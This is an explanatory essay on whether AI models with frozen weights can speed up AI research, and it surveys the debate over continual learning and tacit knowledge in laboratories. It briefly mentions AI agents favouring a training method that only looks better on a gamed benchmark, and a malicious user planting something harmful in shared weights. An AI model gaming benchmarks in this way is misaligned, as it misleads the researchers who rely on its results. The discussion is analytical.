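# Whether AI models with frozen weights can accelerate AI research

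## The question and how a frozen model works

Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use large language models in their own AI research, giving them the means to write code, launch experiments and read the results. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce their answers a piece at a time. Almost all of them stop learning when their training ends, so the numbers inside them, called weights, stay the same however long they work on a project. Researchers disagree about how far such models can accelerate AI research, and about whether the speed-up could compound, with each model helping to build a better one sooner. Some think it is enough for models to be fast, numerous and good at coding. Others think that research depends on judgement and project knowledge that a researcher builds up over months, and that a model that cannot learn on the job will never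 have enough of either.

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that act step by step in a software loop) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* By Anthropic's rating, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured runs without people.

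A person who worked on one project for ninety days would learn which results not to trust, which part of the code tends to break and which promising idea the team had already tried and dropped. If all 30,000 agents worked on that project for the same ninety days, the model behind them would be no more experienced at the end than at the start. Can the laboratory still speed up its research with them? The obvious reason to think so is how many agents it can run. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, whose scenario appears in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, points out that a company with one model as good as a top scientist could run thousands or millions of copies, while fewer than a hundred human researchers may be behind the biggest innovations.

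### Training, release and use

A neural network turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. Its weights, often billions of them, are the numbers it multiplies by, and they store everything the model can do without outside help. To train the network, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, and has the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word). For each weight, the training software works out whether a small increase or decrease would have made the correct token more likely, then adjusts the weight in that direction. After many repetitions, the network predicts well. Further training rewards it for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests, again by making small changes to the weights.

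At release, the developer stops changing the model, saves its weights and puts identical copies on as many machines as it can afford. The company usually starts using the model internally before then. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June.

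A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. The software around the model supplies some text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again with the same weights.

Researchers are looking for ways round this. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own. In the best session, its accuracy on unseen maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions.

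### Weights, context and files

An agent can store knowledge outside its weights in two places, its context and a set of external files. The context is the text a model can read at one time, measured in tokens. It contains the instructions, the conversation so far, the model's own earlier output and any documents it has opened. The files hold notes, logs, code and records of past experiments. The harness is the software around the model that connects the context and the files, and gives the model tools and a loop in which to act. When the model outputs a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. When the context nears its limit, many harnesses replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

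A little notation makes the difference between the three places exact. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write *z*(*s*,*t*) for the internal state of a system after turn *t* of session *s*, and treat its answer to an input *x* as a random draw from a probability distribution *p*( · | *z*(*s*,*t*), *x*). Split that state into weights θ, context *c* and files *m*. The context *c* grows with every turn and goes back to its starting point when the session ends. The files *m* outlast the session, but they can affect an answer only once the harness has copied some of them into *c*. In a frozen model θ is the same throughout. (Pacchiardi and colleagues keep the word "frozen" for a stricter case, a system in which nothing at all carries over from one question to the next. An agent that takes notes is not frozen in their sense, though its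 weights never move.)

So a frozen model can adapt, within limits. Patel (2025) gives an example. He sometimes writes an essay with a model, passage by passage, from an outline. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs are bad. He then rewrites a paragraph himself, tells the model that its draft was poor and pastes in his own version. After that, its suggestions are good. The weights have not changed, but the context now contains both the rejected draft and the version he preferred, and every later prediction depends on them. When he starts another essay in a new session, the first suggestions are bad again. Patel was using the models of spring 2025, and newer ones may need fewer corrections, but the mechanism is the same.

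A harness can save the full transcript of a session. A new session that loaded all of it would put the model back where it was, because the model's behaviour depends only on its weights and its context. But over ninety days an agent can produce far more text than any context holds, so the harness has to pass on a selection or a summary, and the next session works without whatever was left out. Patel describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary did not include the reason for it. Practice does not change the weights, so the thousandth session starts with the same skill as the first. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

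Learning on the job means getting better at a task by doing it and keeping that improvement after the session ends. The technical literature calls this continual learning, but people disagree about what counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues count an external store of notes as one form of it and changes to the weights as another. Patel thinks an AI that has to write Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting) from session to session cannot learn a job properly. Much of the dispute over whether frozen models can accelerate AI research is about whether such notes are good enough.

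### The steps of AI research and what they use

Suppose a team suspects that stricter filtering of its training text would give a better model. Its work has six steps, which use labour (the thinking, coding and checking that people or agents do) and computing power (time on chips).

| Step | In the example | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Is filtering worth a month of the team's time? | Labour |
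| Designing an experiment | How strict a filter, what size of model, what to compare it with | Labour |
| Writing the code | The filter, the training script, the tests | Labour |
| Running it | Training eight small models | Computing power, with some labour to catch crashes |
| Interpreting the result | One model of the eight is better: is that luck? | Labour, and computing power if the team repeats the run |
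| Deciding what comes next | Try it on a large model, vary it or drop it | Labour |

Laboratories tend to divide these steps between two jobs. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power, while research engineers write the code, monitor runs, fix bugs and build datasets. When the workshop met in July 2025, most of AI's value was in engineering. A year later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. Researchers use the term "research taste" for choosing problems, designing experiments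 and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Most of what the table lists is labour, so a supply of cheap labour looks powerful. But agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Favaro and Clark grant that "the doing" now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. Davidson, who takes the prospect of runaway progress seriously, calls limited computing power the strongest objection to it.

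### Three claims that sound alike

The weakest claim is that AI helps researchers, and it is now hard to deny. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

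A much stronger claim is that AI multiplies the pace of research. The research speed-up is how many times faster research advances with AI than without it, given the same computing power for experiments. An engineer who ships eight times as much code does not make eight times as many discoveries. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, an institute that measures what AI systems can do, worked out what that increase in code implies about a researcher's total effective output. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than double this output in every standard economic model he tried. He says that colleagues at METR disagree.

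Even that figure applies to the researcher, not to the progress of the whole field. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the rate of AI progress would double if labour went about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observes, or something like fortyfold. The gap between these estimates leaves room for almost any view of how much AI is speeding up progress now.

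The last claim is that the acceleration sustains itself. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to produce each new model, and AI cuts that to six. If the following models also take six months each, the pace of research has doubled but is no longer increasing. The acceleration sustains itself only if the gaps keep shrinking, say from six months to four and then to less than three, because each model speeds up work on the next by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. If this happens through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

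Toner and colleagues describe several courses that automation could take. Even strong evidence that AI helps with research is consistent with all of them, but only the "explosion" would support all three claims. In that scenario, a boost of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, as AI takes over more of the work. In the "fizzle", AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In another scenario, some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest. In the last, people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, and research may go very fast with humans still at the centre of it.

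### The sceptical argument in four premises

The sceptic can accept that frozen models help researchers a great deal. The target is the step from help to a large research speed-up, and above all to one that feeds itself. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier research depends on taste and project knowledge that researchers gain over months.
2. A frozen model cannot get these from its training, its context or its notes.
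3. Without them, automating the rest of the work speeds research only a little.
4. Training the next model on what the last one found does not make up the loss.

If all four hold, a laboratory needs agents that learn on the job before AI can drive its research, and thousands of frozen copies will not substitute for them. Patel is the best-known source of the underlying worry, though his examples mostly come from ordinary office work. He applied it directly to research in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would work out the algorithm for general intelligence, which people have sought for most of a century. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning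 is a major bottleneck.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Favaro and Clark dispute the first. Ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, they write, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude does well. An opponent can answer the second by saying that good notes and a long context provide enough memory. Anthropic's own experience partly supports the third, since human code review became a bottleneck once agents wrote most of the code, but the amount meant by "only a little" depends on how much of the work is left for people. The fourth matters because a laboratory can keep training new models while the one in use stays frozen. If it trains one every few months, it can put the old model's logs and results into the training data, and the sceptic has to explain why that is too slow,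 or loses too much, to count as learning.

One reply does not dispute the sceptic's premises but denies that models will stay frozen. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If that happens, the sceptic may have been right about frozen models, but it will hardly matter. In August 2026 Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

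## The argument that research needs learning on the job

Patel formed his view by trying to automate his own office work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short text-in, text-out jobs, and still paid people to do the work. He accepted that a model's first attempt might be better than an average person's, but argued that a person improves with criticism, while the model's user can only keep rewording the instructions. He concluded that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and collect small improvements as they practise.

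From this he guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many of the subtasks but could not work as employees. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled.

### Can notes replace practice?

Patel uses a thought experiment about the saxophone to argue that a model can't replace learning on the job by writing down what it learned. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and that at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. In Patel's August 2026 version, the students write the notes themselves and the queue is endless. He claims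 that no text they could write would let a newcomer play well at the first try, however many students had gone before her, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

The example matches the way agents pass notes from one session to the next. How much it proves about a job depends on how closely the job resembles playing an instrument. Research differs in that a researcher can write down why an experiment failed, whereas nobody can learn breath control from written notes.

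Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted Patel's comparison of prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he points out that a model can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens of instruction, look up far more, and write programs for the parts it does badly. Its user can also restart it from the same state as often as it takes to find instructions that work. He is confident that, with enough effort and the right equipment, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. A model that wrote such a program would not have learned to play, but for many employers the result would be just as good. He thinks Patel's other complaints have ordinary fixes too. A model that forgets a writer's style could start each session with a set of the writer's past corrections. A comment in the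 code could explain why an optimisation is there, so that the agent leaves it alone, though he had not tried this second fix.

Patel had already made an exception for software engineering, which is mostly text, when he said he expected summaries to be brittle in other domains. In a February 2026 interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei told him that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that a codebase serves as external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support, because a new engineer might need six months to understand the code and the model had done it by reading. For engineering, Amodei's argument is stronger. But a codebase seldom records the experiments a team ran and abandoned, so reading it replaces less of what a researcher learns in six months than of what an engineer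 learns. Experiments on agent memory test how far good notes can close that gap.

Patel also considered changing the weights by rewarding the model for doing a user's task well. He thought this too clumsy, because somebody has to build practice problems for every subtask, and his video editors got good without any. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks reward training differs from human learning only in degree. He says people at work probably notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to reward training. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he sees both improving.

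His other objection is stronger. At the time, coding agents could not match a person given three hours for a task, which is too little time to learn much on the job. He blamed their failures on poor agent skills and confusion, but granted that learning might well be the limit for Patel's podcast work. Later events fit his account. By Anthropic's own rating, agents now lead a quarter of its research and development. Those agents still have fixed weights, so much of the improvement came from better frozen models. This does not show what will limit agents once they stop getting confused.

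Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the kind of learning Patel describes makes no difference to the course AI is on. Transformer quotes his prediction that scaling up today's systems will produce something indistinguishable from such learning "for free". Lambert already considers existing models general intelligence, so he asks only whether progress will stall. Patel is asking whether a model can hold down a job, so they could both be right.

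### What the laboratories pay for

In December 2025 Patel turned from his own experience to the AI companies' spending. They buy large numbers of training environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task and an automatic score. Some teach a model to find its way around a website, others to build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) is not close.

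People who expect fast progress answer that the training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn. Patel replies that automating a researcher like Ilya Sutskever doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides. A laboratory that pays to train models on slide-making must therefore expect them to keep generalising badly. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who pushed back his estimate of when advanced AI will arrive after seeing how many billions go to doctors, PhDs and other experts for writing questions and worked answers.

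The inference works only if the spending would make little sense to an optimist, but an optimist has several reasons to spend the same way. The most obvious is the need for revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from about $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them. In his example, a firm that bought computing power expecting $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion would go bankrupt. A company in that position needs office customers now, whatever it expects from automated research in two years, and their fees pay for the chips its researchers use.

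Sutskever suggested a less flattering reason in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that teams take inspiration for their environments from the public tests on which they want their next release to look good.

Amodei also gives a technical reason. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, was trained on a narrow set of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 was trained on a broad range of internet text and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in a rough imitation of linear regression. He says Anthropic buys training environments in the hope that a wide enough range of tasks will bring the same jump, not to cover every skill. Tom Reed, a critic of the idea that automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence, notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026)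 that companies have pushed this kind of training for well over a year, and he would have expected them to show such a jump by now.

The method also works today, and learning on the job doesn't. This is how Mowshowitz explains the spending in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise credit the major gains of the preceding months to more computing power for reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.)

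Dwarkesh Patel anticipated another reason, that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again for each customer. He accepts this for browsers and command lines, but says most jobs are full of skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that no one would pay for a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides, and then for another for its next small task. This argument is good for biology and consulting but weaker for an AI company, which has the engineers to build such pipelines and thousands of agents that could use the result.

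So the spending is weak evidence that the companies did not expect human-like learning within a year or two, and it gives little evidence about whether they expect frozen models to automate research. Reed, who shares much of Patel's scepticism, says the industry has converged on coding and AI research as its main targets, which suggests that the companies do expect frozen models to automate research.

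### Weak generalisation and real problems

Sutskever thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and solves every problem there is, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thinks the second will have the better career, and Sutskever says that today's models are like the first, only more so.

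Sutskever takes people's skill at learning mathematics and programming as a sign that they have a better learning method than AI models. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, but their ancestors never needed mathematics or programming. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring her, because she can sense how badly she is driving as she goes. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model gets a score only when it has finished, so it learns nothing from an attempt that takes days until the attempt is over. Sutskever expects the current approach to make some further progress and then stall, and thinks a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

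Amodei accepts that models need trillions of tokens, far more than any person reads, but calls this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He thinks training does part of what evolution does for humans and part of what a lifetime of learning does, and a million tokens of context add what might be days or weeks of reading. Together, he thinks, these may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". If so, the inefficiency is confined to training. Sutskever worries about what training did not cover, which by definition includes at least part of any new research.

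Reed starts from the claim that models get good at what they can practise. For most valuable work, people have written a great deal about the work but left almost no record of doing it, so training a model on that writing is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example does not help where there are no examples. Simulating the work does not help either, because AI researchers in a data centre cannot score a task that they do not yet understand, and because some of the information, such as what customers will choose, does not exist until the customers choose it. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, where the human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. Scores in a sealed laboratory could therefore rise while its models got no better at anything outside. This is an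 example of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They say the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep correcting itself, and they have founded a company based on that idea.

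Reed assumes for the sake of argument that AI research becomes automated, and argues that this would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He makes an exception for coding, where the text is the task itself, and grants that Anthropic gains from being its own customer. A laboratory that studies AI also works on real problems of its own, and its experiments on models give real results. His argument is therefore stronger against a rapid spread from AI research into medicine or business than against a large speed-up in AI research. The risk it does raise for AI research is that agents may use a benchmark to choose between two training methods and pick the one that only looks better.

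### Can a researcher invent an ability it lacks?

Patel doubts that a researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build it. He would be mistaken if he meant that inventors must have the abilities they build. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. Evolution produced creatures that learn, though it involves no understanding. And people have always had the ability to learn, but having it has not shown them how it works.

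A better version of the argument is that a discovery may need years of work in which each failure teaches the researcher something, and a researcher who starts afresh every session may never finish that work. The same two cases then support Patel. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu began the line of machines that led to Deep Blue. He and his colleagues did not need Kasparov's skill, but they spent twelve years learning on the job what worked. Evolution worked without such learning, but it took hundreds of millions of years.

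Patel's own example from the history of AI is OpenAI's o1, the company's first "reasoning" model, released about two years after GPT-4. He says the idea of training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers looks simple in retrospect, yet it still took that long. Mowshowitz replies that the two years were spent having the idea and committing to it, and that carrying it out took about four months once people knew it worked. He means this as encouragement, but if his estimate is right, agents that only write code quickly would have shortened the four months without changing most of the two years.

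Researchers also need to know whether an invention works. Reed says that evolution had a varied set of real problems to select on, and that a sealed group of AI researchers could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better. Human researchers already face a similar problem. In November 2025 Google presented Nested Learning, a design in which some layers of the network update quickly and others slowly. According to Transformer, a model of this kind beat standard ones on several benchmarks, but Google had tested only how well it kept old memories, not whether it could learn new skills in real settings. A laboratory could test this by using rival designs on its own projects for a few months, which would be slow but would not require the AI researcher to be a good learner.

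Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, gave the most direct answer to Patel. Commenting under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he agreed with most of it but seriously disagreed about timing. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028. He expects AI to take over coding first and speed up the search for better algorithms, so that advances that seem to belong in 2032 arrive four years early. In his scenario, the first solution is to retrain the model on recent work every week and then every day, and a more elegant method later replaces this crude one.

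On this account, the agents only have to speed up the existing search, and no single agent has to learn like a child. A commenter on Patel's December essay suggests that someone who thinks the problem is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace might find, a few years from now, that the remaining 5 to 15 years have shrunk to between one and three. That would require research to run five times as fast at either end of the range. Redwood Research guesses that labour running five times as fast would only double the pace of research. So Kokotajlo has a good answer to how frozen agents could make the discovery, but it depends on a large research speed-up, which contradicts the sceptic's third premise.

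Greenblatt expects the same order of events for another reason. He thinks companies can make up for models' slow learning with vast amounts of practice, and will probably fully automate AI research before any model matches the best people at learning from few examples.

Others suspect that the problem is easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas forecast a satisfying solution in 2026, which has less than three months left. By February, Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. He named longer contexts as one route, which he regards as engineering, not research. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Patel that the problem felt like a limitation that holds until someone finds "a magic trick". Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, thinks the field is three to five big papers away from a solution. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting,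 the tendency of a network to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new, "totally curable".

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that forgetting is only part of the difficulty. A system that learned as people do would also have to gather training data from its own experience and work out for itself what problem it was solving. People now choose the data and do most of the work of defining the problem. Several of the optimists work for or have founded companies that would profit from a solution, and none of them has yet shown one working at scale.

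### An explosion through deployment

Patel expects learning on the job to cause an intelligence explosion that would not require a model to write a better successor.

Suppose a company has a model that learns on the job about as well as a person, and sends copies to work in law firms, hospitals and film studios. The company then combines what the copies have learned. Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents might bring their experience back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. One model would then in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, which people cannot do because they cannot merge their brains. Patel wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that such a model might become a superintelligence in practice "quite rapidly", even if nobody improved the algorithm again. How quickly this happened would depend on how many employers adopted the model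 and let it learn from their work.

Sutskever similarly imagines releasing something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. He thinks very rapid economic growth is possible but hard to predict, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

In December 2025 Patel did not expect the first company with a model that learns on the job to pull far ahead of its rivals. He thought this ability would improve gradually, as learning from examples in the context did after GPT-3, and might take another 5 to 10 years to reach a human level. Rivals would work out each step from the released product and copy it. The returns would also shrink, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything the others had missed.

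By August 2026 Patel gave more weight to the leader's advantage. He argued that the best model would attract the hardest work and the most feedback, and so improve the most. Companies would also feel pressure to release their strongest models earlier, because a model kept for private use would not learn from customers. A customer who changed supplier would lose something like an employee with months of experience. These claims are in tension with the earlier ones. If a thousand consultants learn most of what there is to learn, a rival with a thousand consultants can catch up. Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to more experience fall, because nobody has a model that learns on the job in this way.

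Patel also says that merging many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating a single customer's, and that a malicious user might plant something harmful in the shared model. Personal weights are also expensive to run. Chips work efficiently only when they serve many requests with the same weights, more than 2,400 at once for DeepSeek V3 by his estimate, and a lone user with a private copy might need a hundred times the computing power. Greenblatt adds that the learning itself might take a great deal of computation, which would slow the process down. Large organisations would therefore get such models first, and an AI laboratory running 30,000 agents at once is large enough. The start-up Engram already hopes to sell something similar. Its founders explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights,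 so that it has a long-serving employee's knowledge of the company.

The commenter under Patel's December essay thinks a company could get much of this with today's methods. Tens of thousands of frozen copies would do the work and report where they fell short. Other agents would build practice tasks for the missing skills, and the company would train the next version on them. The system might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a new job sooner, because so many copies would be collecting it. The commenter makes an exception for skills like winning a war, since no one can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Long research projects have a milder form of the same problem, because a laboratory can run many small experiments at once but goes through each project only once.

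## Tacit knowledge in machine-learning research

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. A researcher can seldom write down everything she learned from a project for a newcomer. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, or while believing a wrong explanation. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of every disease and still be unable to recognise a disease in a patient until he has practised at the bedside.

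Polanyi explains this by distinguishing what a person attends to from what they rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that a person cannot say what they are relying on. An instructor can name some of the movements in a skill, but pupils still have to find out for themselves how to combine them.

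Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock after those syllables, but could not correctly identify them when asked. A neural network similarly learns from many examples without anyone stating a rule. So a model may well learn something that nobody can put into words, if its developers have enough examples of people using that knowledge. The sceptic's second premise, that a frozen model cannot get a researcher's knowledge, therefore depends partly on what examples researchers leave behind.

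### Copying the TEA laser

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in a laboratory is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. It is about the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The laser worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the maximum pressure of earlier designs. The hard part was sending an even electric discharge through the gas without an arc forming. The equipment was fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories from which their know-how came.

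Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, some with internal reports as well as journal articles. Laboratories succeeded after visits and phone calls to one that already had a working laser, or after someone moved between laboratories. Of the twelve main transfers of know-how he traced, four involved someone spending a long period at the other laboratory. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed.

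Secrecy explains some of this. Competing physicists answered a visitor's questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. But complete openness would not have been enough, because the people who had built the laser did not know which of its features mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory could see why another group's laser worked only because he had enough experience to notice the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant. For one version, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found such electrodes impossible to make. Two others succeeded with cruder ones, one by filing them roughly to shape from templates and the other, an American group, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

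Collins chose a new, experimental field, which he thought probably showed the effect unusually clearly, but it was not the only example. Russian physicists measured the quality of sapphire crystals (how slowly their vibrations die away) about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurements, in the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

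Know-how is easier to pass on in machine learning than in laser physics because a laboratory can copy a program exactly. The copy will do what the original did if the machines and data are the same. Much of what a visitor to a laser laboratory had to see for herself is already in the code. But the code doesn't include the abandoned experiments or show which settings the researchers would now choose differently.

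### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Decades later, Collins concluded that his early work had conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he separates in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules for using a language, belongs to a society.

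In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know, a problem he calls "mismatched saliences". Much of what the laser builders passed on was relational. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he sees no way to spell out collective knowledge by building step by step on what we know now. Most skilled work mixes all three. A machine can do a great deal of what a master baker does, but Collins thinks that judging how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal takes collective knowledge.

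Language models are a difficult case for Collins's category of collective tacit knowledge. His own example was language, and models now write it fluently although nobody gave them its rules. He would not say that the models know the language, because they do not share our social life, but what matters in a laboratory is whether they can do the work. Collins also allowed that a genius might one day explain the social scientifically. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects to the category itself. He argues that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting, and gives no reason to believe in knowledge that belongs to a group. If Turner is right, a model might learn much of what Collins calls collective knowledge from records of those interactions, and a great many of these are on the internet.

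Relational knowledge is probably the larger obstacle for AI research, because even a fact that a team could easily write down is no use to a model if nobody does. Collins finds this kind of tacit knowledge the least interesting in theory, because little stops people from writing it down. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks it deserves more attention, since secrets blur the line between tacit and explicit knowledge.

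### What machine-learning researchers know

Researchers monitor a model's training through its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 1/50,000, so its loss starts near ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The loss usually falls steeply and then slowly. An experienced researcher can tell at a glance whether a spike in the curve will recover, or whether the loss is falling so smoothly and quickly that the answers must have leaked into the input. This resembles Polanyi's example of a doctor recognising a disease. In Collins's terms it is closest to somatic knowledge, though it has little to do with the body.

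Sometimes a training run diverges, meaning that its loss shoots up and stays high. The cause might be the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), a bad batch of data, a numerical error or a faulty chip. There are too many possibilities to check one by one on an expensive run, so an engineer needs a sense of which to try first.

Some of this knowledge gets written down. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the loss diverged, they found they could rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate. Such entries give the symptom, the attempted fix and the result, and a reader can learn a good deal from a few hundred of them. They give less information about why the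 engineer suspected one cause before the others.

Training guides try to supply this tacit knowledge. In his 2019 guide, Andrej Karpathy advises readers to check that the loss starts at the value for random guessing, and then that the network can memorise a handful of examples, before they attempt anything larger. Google researchers published a longer guide to tuning in 2023, and explained that research papers tend to leave out the process behind a result to tell a cleaner story.

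Researchers also know which published results to distrust. They rarely publish failed attempts to repeat someone else's work, so a newcomer either hears about a failure from colleagues or spends a month repeating it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites an effort by Edward Raff to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, which succeeded for 162. A team's knowledge of its own code and past failures is even less public. Outsiders have no way to get this relational knowledge, and some of it exists only in one engineer's memory.

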